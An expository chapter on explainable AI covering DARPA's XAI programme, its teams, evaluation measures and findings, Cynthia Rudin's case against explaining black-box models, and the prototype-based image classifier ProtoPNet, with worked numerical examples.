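*Deep explanation* means altering a deep network so that it learns more readable features, or adding a part that produces explanations. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley, added such a part. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that answers questions about photographs. When asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about one picture, it outputs "no", a sentence mentioning the hot dog and toppings, and a map that highlights the hot dog.

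One part of the network predicts the answer. Another part takes the image, the question and the predicted answer, and gives a weight to each cell in a 14 × 14 grid of image features. It then uses the weighted features to write a sentence, one word at a time. It learned this from tens of thousands of reasons that people had written for correct answers.

Park and colleagues call these justifications post-hoc because the answer comes first. The training also rewards sentences that resemble a person's reasons, so it encourages plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. The model uses one map to weigh regions of the image when it chooses an answer and a separate map for the explanation. In their tests, the answer map had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the regions people had marked as evidence, compared with 0.34 for the explanation map. On photographs of human activities, the correlations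 were 0.01 and 0.39. The explanation map therefore matched the regions people had marked more closely, even though it had not shaped the answer. When the model wrongly labelled a photograph "vacuuming", it highlighted a vacuum-like object and produced a sentence to match.

The *interpretable models* strategy, a form of interpretability by design, replaces the opaque model with one whose structure people can read. A team led by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used and-or graphs, in which an "and" node splits something into parts that belong together and an "or" node lists alternatives. For a given scene, the system builds a parse graph, a tree that records the parts it found, how it combined them and with what confidence. From this it can also derive why it chose the action it took and what would have happened after a different one. The graph still relies on features from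 deep networks, so a user could see that the system had combined a person and a cup into "drinking", but not why it had detected a cup.

*Model induction* leaves the original model unchanged, experiments on it and infers a simpler, approximate model from the results. DARPA's example was LIME. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018), from the company Charles River Analytics, describes a method that looks further inside the network. It first trains autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, to condense the activity of the network's layers into a small set of "concepts". It then includes and removes concepts, records the output and builds a causal model in which each layer's concepts depend only on those of the layer before.

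In a pedestrian-detection network, one concept had an expected effect of 0.097 on the output. For one photograph, its effect was 0.13, the largest of any concept. These numbers come from interventions on the network's features, which provide better evidence than a heatmap. But the concept was named "level3_feat3", and a person still had to look at pictures of it and decide what it represented.

### The accuracy chart

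Gunning's slides for bidders included a chart that plotted prediction accuracy against explainability. It showed deep learning as accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees, which classify by a series of simple questions, as easier to explain but less accurate. Other methods were scattered between them. DARPA hoped to make methods across the field more explainable without losing accuracy, and to give future developers a choice of techniques for different needs.

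The horizontal axis is labelled "Explainability (notional)", and Gunning and Aha also call their version of the graph notional. The points don't come from running the methods on any data set, and there was no agreed unit of explainability to plot. In its call, DARPA described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research challenge in its own right. A method's position would also vary with the task, because a decision tree can grow to thousands of branches that nobody can follow, and on some data a simple model is as accurate as a deep network.

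DARPA worded its call more carefully than the picture, writing that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable. But it also called the tension between accuracy and explainability "inherent". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, later objected to that assumption.

### Teams, money and schedule

DARPA published its call for proposals in August 2016, and work began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed systems, each of which combined machine learning with research on how people use computers. The two challenge areas were data analytics and autonomy. Data analytics meant classifying events in images, video, text and other data. Autonomy meant explaining agents that had learned by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, in simulated missions or games.

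| Lead organisation | Approach | Area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks that justify their answers in words and by pointing | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models inferred by experiments on a trained network | Both |
| UCLA | Parse graphs of scenes and tasks | Both |
| Oregon State University | Game-playing agents with an added explanation network | Autonomy |
| PARC | A simulated drone whose flight path divides into explainable segments | Autonomy |
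| Carnegie Mellon University | Readable decision policies, and tracing choices back to training data | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Answers about images and films, with the visual evidence | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Matching single units of a network to concepts such as "wheel" | Data analytics |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models of activities, such as cooking | Data analytics |
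| Texas A&M University | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
| Rutgers University | Choosing the training examples that best convey a model's inference | Data analytics |

In 2016 Gunning expected eight to twelve development teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would receive $8.8 million to $22 million a year in total. These figures were forecasts, and the call did not set the amount of funding.

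A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey writes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he was on the team with Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, some four decades after MYCIN. DARPA had asked for a summary of psychological theories and then a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work.

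The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the programme. Phase 1, for demonstrations, lasted 18 months, and Phase 2, for further evaluations, was to last 30. DARPA reported on its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that the teams had shown first versions of their systems in May 2018. It promised a library of reusable software as the final delivery.

### From explanation to reliance

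Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out the conceptual model behind the evaluation. A user forms a rough mental model of how the system works from the instructions, then revises it through explanations and experience. A better mental model should improve the user's performance on the task and replace blanket trust or mistrust with appropriate reliance.

Every link in this chain was a hypothesis. Hoffman and colleagues cite work in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even wrongly. They also warn that an explanation can overwhelm people with detail, suppress their curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) points to evidence that a system's errors can lower trust even when they don't affect the overall result.

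Because one link may fail while another holds, the evaluators needed a measure for each. The framework had five:

- **Explanation goodness.** Researchers who did not build the system judge its explanations against a checklist, for properties such as clarity and precision.
- **Satisfaction.** Users who have worked with the system rate whether its explanations seem complete, useful and sufficiently detailed.
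- **Mental model.** Users predict what the system will do in new cases, ideally with a confidence rating and a reason.
- **Task performance.** The experimenter counts how often users succeed at the job the system is meant to support.
- **Appropriate trust and reliance.** The experimenter checks whether users know when to follow the system and when not to. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because it changes with experience.

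Satisfaction ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they are the weakest evidence. To test their rating scale, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference but not a statistically significant one by the usual threshold. The bad explanations were also deliberately sparse and partly incorrect, so the test can't show whether the scale would detect a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model. Later researchers have doubted the mental model measure as well. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither subjective ratings nor mental model tests predict well how a person and an AI perform together.

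### Scoring one image task

The teams were to compare four conditions: the system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a control, a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. DARPA illustrated data analytics with a picture labelled "Two trucks performing a loading activity". Suppose an analyst sees 100 pictures with this label and must accept or reject each one. Before the experiment, independent judges score the explanations for goodness. The invented results below cover the other four measures.

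| | Control | No explanation | Partial explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels from the system | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct labels the analyst accepts | 76 | 65 | 64 | 63 |
| False alarms the analyst rejects | 3 of 20 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Right decisions in total | 79 | 70 | 76 | 83 |
| Correct predictions of the system's output | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
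| Satisfaction, out of 5 | – | – | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The full explanation adds 13 right decisions to the same system's total. The analyst now accepts 10 false alarms instead of 25 but rejects two more correct labels, so reliance has become more appropriate overall. Compared with the control, though, the gain is only four decisions, because the explainable system is less accurate. A study without the control would not show this. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, likewise want measures of performance to cover both the AI's own capability and the joint human-AI result. In this example, an experimenter who asked only about satisfaction would choose the partial explanation.

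Park and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with people. Participants saw a photograph, a question and the correct answer, but not the system's answer, and judged whether the system had been right. It had been right half the time. Participants judged correctly in 57.5% of cases without an explanation, 61.5% with only a sentence, and 70% with a sentence and a map. For human activities, the figures were 51.5%, 76.5% and 80.5%.

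These are big gains, but the participants knew the correct answer, which an analyst would not. If the correct answer was "yes" and the explanation read like a reason for "no", they could infer that the system was wrong. The experiment shows that the explanations reveal what the system answered, but not that they help a person who has to find the truth.

### Common test problems

DARPA's original plan would have made the teams' results comparable. In Phase 1, each team would use its own test problems. In Phase 2, called "Comparative Evaluations", all teams in a challenge area would work on common problems defined by the government evaluator. The evaluator would supply the data and the participants, and would test existing machine learning methods with a basic interface as a baseline. DARPA wanted the problems to vary and become harder so that nobody could build a system around a single test.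 In November 2017, Gunning was still listing candidate problems, including visual question answering, activity recognition, strategy games and vehicle control.

The 2019 article by Gunning and Aha describes a looser arrangement. The developers and the evaluator together select the problems for Phase 2, now titled "Government Evaluations", and the schedule no longer mentions common problems. The teams instead shared a template of measures and conditions that the Naval Research Laboratory had prepared with IHMC's help.

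With such a template, a team can find out whether its explanations help its own users, but comparing strategies across teams is much harder. If one team's explanations add ten points on cooking videos and another's add five on drone missions, the difference may come from the tasks or the participants rather than the explanations. Testing all teams on common problems would make comparison easier, and could also have provided data for the accuracy chart. The axes on Gunning's 2017 evaluation slide are learning performance and explanation effectiveness, which takes the place of notional explainability.

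## What the DARPA programme found (2018–2021)

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Matt Turek, who by then managed the programme and co-wrote its published retrospective, presented the results in July 2021. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, he counts 10,800 participants who did an experiment unsupervised, for example on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 whom researchers guided in person or by video call. Testing on this scale was unusual. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later reviewed more than 18,000 papers and found that researchers who claim their systems are explainable to humans often don't test that claim on people.

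Turek concluded that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that give decisions alone. Turek also concluded that explanations improved people's results only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help, and that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make people do worse.

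Turek adds that measures of both preference and performance can change over time, so a single session is a poor guide. His last conclusion is about trust. A team at Berkeley let people give a self-driving system written rules, which raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. However, this increase is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, and the May 2019 report he cites beside it covers only Phase 1. The teams' own papers give a better idea of how strong the evidence is.

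### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

The team at Rutgers University explained outputs by showing people examples from the training data. It chose them by Bayesian teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson. The teacher looks for examples that will lead a learner to a particular conclusion, here the AI's output, and a program stands in for the human learner while the teacher searches. For a set of examples D and an output Θ, the rule is

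P(teacher picks D) ∝ P(learner concludes Θ after seeing D) × P(D)

where P(D) expresses any prior preference, such as one for small sets. Suppose the AI has labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", and the teacher can choose among three sets with no prior preference. After seeing them, the simulated learner gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These add up to 1.5, so the teacher picks the first set with probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, the second with 0.33 and the third with 0.07. A good lesson leads the person to expect "flagpole", although the picture shows a barn.

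In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier had given a photograph. They chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on two thirds of them. The 76 participants without explanations predicted 85.3% of its correct answers but only 32.5% of its errors, because they mostly assumed it would choose the same label they would. The 66 participants with helpful examples and heatmaps predicted 78.9% of the correct answers and 44.0% of the errors. Overall, participants predicted 49.8% of the classifier's labels correctly without explanations and 55.0% with them.

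These figures agree with Turek's conclusion that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. They also show a cost when it is right, and the overall gain depends on how often the classifier fails. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right nine times in ten, the totals would be:

without explanations: 0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5 = 80.0%

with explanations: 0.9 × 78.9 + 0.1 × 44.0 = 75.4%

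At these rates, explanations improve the overall result only if the classifier is wrong in more than about 36% of cases. That threshold might change with a better classifier, because people might adjust to it. But an experiment in which the classifier made so many errors can't establish that explanations would help with a system good enough to use.

### Radiologists and a pneumothorax classifier

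The Rutgers team then applied the method to chest X-rays. Turek presents this as joint work with GE Healthcare and notes that a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is a common battlefield injury. The classifier gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a pneumothorax, and a final step classifies the X-ray as positive if enough pixels have a high enough probability. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used the map of these probabilities as the heatmap, so it shows the numbers the final step uses but not why a pixel got a high probability.

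To choose examples, the program drew 10,000 random sets of four training films. Each set had one of the AI's true positives, one true negative, one false positive and one false negative. The program fitted the final step to those four films alone and checked how it would label the new film. It kept sets that led to the AI's own label with near certainty.

Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. In the first block of eight films, they diagnosed each film, studied the four examples with their heatmaps, looked at the heatmap of the film itself and predicted the AI's answer. On average, they predicted it correctly for 6 of the 8 films, compared with 4 expected from guessing. In their own diagnoses, they rated films with a pneumothorax only about 21 points higher than films without one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Turek summarised the result by saying that the radiologists predicted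 the algorithm better than the condition.

That result also has a less flattering explanation. The AI classifies a film as positive when enough of its pixels have a high probability, and the participants saw a picture of those probabilities before they answered. Someone who sees a large bright area can predict "positive" without knowing how the AI came to mark it.

In the other two blocks, the participants also saw the AI's answer and decided whether to certify the AI for similar films. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Folke and colleagues take this as a sign of appropriate trust. But the results did not reliably differ between the block that included the four examples and the one that included only the film's own heatmap, so there is no evidence that the Bayesian teaching examples improved these decisions.

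The study also had no block without explanations. Because the participants could read X-rays, they could certify more right answers than wrong ones just by certifying the AI whenever it agreed with them. They seem to have largely done this, since they gave agreement with the AI as a reason for 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. In a few more encouraging comments, participants said they had refused to certify a correct answer because the AI had done badly on certain types of case, such as lungs with earlier surgery. DARPA had hoped for this kind of reasoning about where a system fails, but eight people are too few to show how common it is.

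### Guided Zoom

Turek's example of explanation methods improving accuracy, Guided Zoom, involved no users. He credits the work behind it to Berkeley, but Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, who wrote *Guided Zoom* (2018), were at Boston University, Adobe and two Italian institutions. The method relies on the fact that a network's second or third choice is often right when its first is wrong. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, their network's top answer was correct for 86.9% of images, but the correct breed was among its top five for 98.9%.

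The method works as follows:

1. For each training photograph that the network classifies correctly, a heatmap method finds the spot that most supports the answer, and the program cuts out a patch around it.
2. The program blacks out that spot and repeats the search up to twice, as long as the network still gets the photograph right. For a bird, the patches might show the head, then the tail, then a wing.
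3. A second network learns to name the class from these patches.
4. For a new photograph, the program takes the first network's top three or five classes, finds the patches that support each one, and has the second network score them.
5. The program combines the scores, with a weight of 0.4 for the original network and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three patches.

Suppose the first network gives one species a probability of 0.50 and a similar species 0.45. The second network gives the first species 0.4 on each of its three patches, and the similar species 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The total is then 0.44 for the first species (0.20 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.04) and 0.62 for the similar one (0.18 + 0.24 + 0.14 + 0.06), so the program changes its answer to the similar species.

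Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% for birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% for dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% for aircraft. A version of the paper gives slightly higher figures for dogs and aircraft, 88.4% and 89.1%. Bargal and colleagues also improved a stronger bird classifier, from 86.5% to 87.7%. The gains are consistent, but the method adds a second network that sees parts of the picture close up. Bargal and colleagues compare it with other classifiers, but not with the same second network trained on patches from random places, so it's unclear how much of the gain is due to the heatmaps.

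Turek also writes that the technique confirms that the classifier is "looking in the correct locations", but it only checks whether the evidence resembles the evidence behind correct answers in training. If the first network relied on the chest-drain shortcut, the second would learn from patches of tubing, and Guided Zoom would reinforce the error.

### A procedure for finding an agent's faults

Oregon State University's team studied people who watched an AI play a strategy game and had to judge when they would let it play for them. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues) describes how the team changed its approach. In its first experiment, 124 people saw no explanation, a heatmap, bars showing the rewards the AI expected, or both the heatmap and the bars. Only the group that saw both described the AI's workings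 significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. In every group, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to another, with no sign of improvement over 14 decisions.

The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an AI that had no coherent picture of its own. It built an agent that plans by predicting the next states of the game, and used the agent's tree of predictions as the explanation. In a study of 22 people, those who saw the tree made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while those whose agent did not look ahead made 20. But participants still had to work out for themselves how to use the explanations.

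Oregon State adapted its remedy from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training. In the version for AI, a facilitator explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator and the person assessing the agent discuss what should have happened, what did happen and why, and the assessor writes down what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from the decisions as a whole.

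Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only some people, randomly assigned, followed the review. The agent's displayed reasoning contained ten bugs. The team took these from the agent's real errors and exaggerated those that were too small to notice. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had one building to produce them and each building can make only one per round.

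| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that were real bugs) | 18% | 12% |

People who followed the review made more reports, and a larger share of those reports was correct. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, and recall was about three times as high. Dodge and colleagues present the result under the heading of "high recall", though it was high only by comparison. Even with the agent's reasoning on the screen and a procedure for reading it, the average participant missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and most reports were false alarms.

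### Agents with nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics built causal models by experimenting on a trained network, but it had trouble with the AI itself. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues trained an agent to play the arcade game Amidar (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, 2021). The agent dodged enemies at the last moment and appeared to plan its route. The researchers wanted explanations such as "It turned west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have gone straight on."

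The explanations made no sense, so the team spent a long time looking for errors in its explanation software before it tested the Amidar agent. When the researchers removed enemies, or marked part of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule to explain. A fluent but false story about avoiding enemies would have convinced most viewers. Training on varied situations reduced the problem. In another game, after training on 10,000 variants, one algorithm coped with 90% of new variants, and the type used for Amidar with 80%.

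The team's final study provides some of the programme's better evidence that explanations can improve performance. Participants defended a base in the game StarCraft 2 and chose when to hand some of their troops to an AI. After receiving explanations, they understood better when the AI would do well and achieved better results with it. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. However, they had designed the task to be too demanding for one person, with an AI that helped in some situations and hurt in others. An earlier version had failed because nobody could explain the AI it needed in the hour available. The result therefore shows that explanations can help under conditions chosen to suit them, but gives little idea of how often real work meets those conditions.

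### The outcome against the aims

The studies provide some evidence that users understood the AI better, as DARPA had hoped, and the StarCraft experiment provides some evidence that they managed it better. The evidence that they trusted it appropriately is weaker, because the explanations may have had little effect on the radiologists' decisions.

The programme also succeeded mostly with users who have more time than the analyst DARPA had in mind. The after-action review is for someone who can stop the game and spend 10 to 40 minutes on one decision. Charles River gave its explanations between rounds because the AI was too complex to explain during play. Another success, an interactive tool from Carnegie Mellon University, suits an auditor looking for "poisoned" classifiers, which attackers have altered so that a hidden trigger in an image causes a wrong output. Turek reports that, as of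 September 2020, a person using the tool identified poisoned classifiers better than automated systems alone.

Clancey (2019) had given a reason to expect this while the programme was under way. He told a National Academies panel that what counts as explainable depends on what a person is doing, including whether they have seconds or weeks to decide, and that the programme's first phase had not considered this. He argued that explanation can't be a module that developers add to a finished system. Such a module, he said, would not have kept the Boeing 737 Max 8 from crashing, because the problem was how designers had fitted the automation to pilots' work. Clancey was a member of the programme's psychology team and stressed that he did not mean to criticise the programme. Oregon State's experiment supports his argument, because both groups received identical explanations and differed only in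 how they worked with them.

Clancey and Hoffman also complained that much of this was already known. *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, their 2021 article, notes that earlier work on tutoring programs had uncovered many of the same challenges. The Oregon State team reached a similar view through experiments and came to treat using explanations as a form of learning rather than as receiving a finished product.

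*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises the field as a whole, arguing that common tools, including LIME, confuse correlation with causation. This criticism applies less to Charles River's approach, in which researchers changed one thing at a time in the game and watched what the agent did. But many different changes would have altered any given decision, and Druce and colleagues found no reliable way to pick the few worth showing to a user.

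The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) describes the technical aim as a "portfolio of methods" covering the trade-off between performance and explainability. The programme produced many methods, but without common test problems, a developer still can't tell which offers the better balance of the two. Turek's version of the accuracy chart includes the programme's own techniques but still describes the trade-off as "notional" in its title.

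DARPA had also promised a library of reusable software. *XAITK* (2021), published in the same journal issue as the programme's retrospective, presents an explainable AI toolkit. The work on poisoned classifiers contributed to TrojAI, an IARPA programme on hidden triggers. IARPA funds research for the intelligence agencies.

In the second half of his 2021 talk, Turek turned to how to evaluate an AI's decisions when there is no right answer. He drew on medical imaging, where several radiologists outline the same tumour differently and a program's outline can be compared with all of theirs. He proposed giving difficult scenarios to trusted human decision-makers and to an AI, then scoring how closely the AI's pattern of choices matched theirs. This comparison uses only the AI's responses, so the AI does not have to explain them.

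## ProtoPNet: classifying an image by comparing its parts with training examples (2018–2019)

Many of DARPA's teams kept a model that nobody could read and added something to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against doing this wherever a wrong output can damage people's health or take away their freedom. She argues that developers should instead build models whose own computation people can follow. Most of her evidence comes from tabular data, such as criminal records. Her group at Duke University built ProtoPNet, an image classifier, to try to show that the argument also holds for photographs.

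### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or that its owner keeps secret. In this debate, an explanation is usually a second model meant to reproduce most of what the black box does. Rudin argues that this second model has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box in every respect, the two would be the same model and nobody would need the original. If the second model is wrong in 10% of cases, a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any of them.

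An explanation can also match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But most scores of this kind use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that is not given it. Rudin would call such a model a summary of the predictions rather than an explanation.

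An explanation may also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin prints two heatmaps of the same dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Researchers often show only the map for the correct class, which hides this similarity. When something goes wrong, a developer who has a black box and an explanation has to troubleshoot two models.

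Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, calling it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Rudin also criticises DARPA's accuracy chart, partly because it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are worse. On records from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors, was about as accurate as a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

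Readable models can also lead to better data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by 1% at most. Performance improved much more when the team read the models, found errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessed it.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose accuracy on a data set is close to the best, to explain why an accurate and readable model should exist. Because data sets are finite, many quite different models may fit one almost equally well. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This gives a reason to search for one but doesn't prove that the search will succeed, and Rudin concedes that it can take hard computation and a lot of expert time. Rudin's essay includes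 a proposal to forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

### The reply

The main reply is that an approximation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning. They quote the philosopher Páez, who points out that scientists learn a great deal from idealisations that are literally false. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, yet a student who knows it can predict how heating a gas changes its pressure. Similarly, a doctor who can predict how a change in the input would alter the output has some understanding of the model.

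This weakens Rudin's argument but does not defeat it. An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful, and some post-hoc explanations are not approximations at all. CheXNet's patch scores and a constant add up exactly to its output, so a map of the scores is incomplete but not wrong. However, an idealisation is safe only for people who know where it fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure, but a clinician usually has no such rule for telling whether a heatmap is misleading for a particular patient.

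Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, agree that any explanation loses information, so they want researchers to measure how faithful it is for a given task or kind of input instead of declaring it faithful or not. But they apply the same standard to models that are called interpretable by design, and argue that this claim must be checked too. Their example is attention, the set of weights with which many language networks combine words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

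Simple models also have this problem. According to *No silver bullet*, an explanation read off a decision tree can be correct and still include many conditions that made no difference, so a program has to compute the shortest version.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's own examples mostly have inputs that are meaningful in themselves, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. A single pixel has no such meaning, and Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images. For images, Rudin's essay therefore claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a deep network without losing accuracy.

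### Whole images as prototypes

The group's first attempt compared entire images. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. For handwritten digits, the encoder turned 784 pixels into 40 numbers. The network also learned 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers. To classify a digit, it computed the squared distance from the digit's list to each prototype, and a final layer of weights converted the 15 distances into scores for the ten digits. Because the prototypes had the same format as encoded images, the decoder could draw them as pictures.

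Training minimised a sum of four terms:

cost = classification error + 0.05 × (R + R₁ + R₂)

R is the difference between the original images and the rebuilt ones. R₁, the average squared distance from a prototype to the nearest training image, keeps the prototypes realistic. R₂, the average squared distance from a training image to the nearest prototype, spreads the prototypes out so that every image has one nearby. In an experiment with pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like cars when Li and colleagues removed R₁, and several were near-duplicates when they removed R₂.

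The network was almost as accurate as an ordinary convolutional network. It classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for the ordinary network. In the car experiment, where the task was to name the viewing angle, it scored 93.5% and the ordinary network scored 94.2%, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154.

The explanations were mostly easy to read, but one prototype had odd weights. The final layer multiplies each distance by a weight, so a negative weight lowers a digit's score more when the image is far from the prototype. This prototype looked like a 2, but its weight for 2 was only −2.69, compared with −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. An image unlike it therefore had its score for 7 lowered more than its score for 2. Li and colleagues suggest that the prototype resembles a 7 if one hides its tail and an 8 if one joins two of its ends. That may be right,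 but they came up with this explanation after seeing the weights. They describe the model's explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes", but their conclusion claims more modestly that a reader can "partially trace" the path to a classification.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when the training images are natural photographs. Whole-image prototypes also can't show which part of one bird resembles which part of another. ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", therefore has no decoder, and each of its prototypes represents part of an image, shown as a patch from a real training photograph. Removing the decoder also made the network easier to train.

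This work had defence funding but was not part of DARPA's programme. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a grant to Rudin from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where one of them worked. The list of eleven developer teams and their partners that DARPA presented in November 2017 does not include Duke, although Rudin's essay thanks DARPA along with several other funders.

### From latent patches to a species

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an existing network, such as the 121-layer design used in CheXNet, followed by two added layers. The output is a 7 × 7 grid of latent patches, as in CheXNet. The added layers make each patch a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1.

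A prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 200 bird species and gave each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in total. For a latent patch z and a prototype p, both with D numbers, the squared distance is

d² = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + … + (z_D − p_D)²

and the network converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a patch matches the prototype exactly. The similarity is highest at d² = 0 and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network computes 49 similarities and keeps only the largest. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these 2,000 maxima, with its own set of weights. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

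This invented example has two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each, and uses natural logarithms and ε = 0.0001. The table gives the distance from each prototype to its closest patch in the image.

| Prototype | Smallest d² | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.02 | log(1.02 / 0.0201) | 3.93 |
| A, second | 0.10 | log(1.10 / 0.1001) | 2.40 |
| B, first | 0.30 | log(1.30 / 0.3001) | 1.47 |
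| B, second | 1.0 | log(2.0 / 1.0001) | 0.69 |

Let a prototype have the weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The scores and the probability of A are then

score of A = 3.93 + 2.40 = 6.32 (before rounding the terms)

score of B = 1.47 + 0.69 = 2.16

probability of A = e^6.32 / (e^6.32 + e^2.16) ≈ 98.5%

The logarithm gives close matches so much influence that one near-perfect match can outweigh several loose ones. If the smallest distance in the table fell from 0.02 to 0.002, the similarity would rise from 3.93 to 6.17, a gain larger than the whole score of class B. Halving the largest distance, from 1.0 to 0.5, would add only 0.41.

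Chen and colleagues show such a calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype showing the species' head, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to one showing the species' wing. The network adds these and the other weighted similarities and identifies the species correctly. The reader gets a table with a training example and a number in each row. The network computes its answer from these numbers, whereas in Berkeley's system a separate part of the network wrote the sentences after the answer.

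### Training the prototypes

Chen and colleagues start by fixing the final weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. They then train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together to minimise

classification error + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two added terms count. For each training image, the cluster cost (Clst) takes the smallest d² between any of the image's patches and any prototype of its own class, then averages this over all images. The separation cost (Sep) does the same with the prototypes of all other classes and puts a minus sign in front:

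Clst = average of min d² to own-class prototypes

Sep = −(average of min d² to other-class prototypes)

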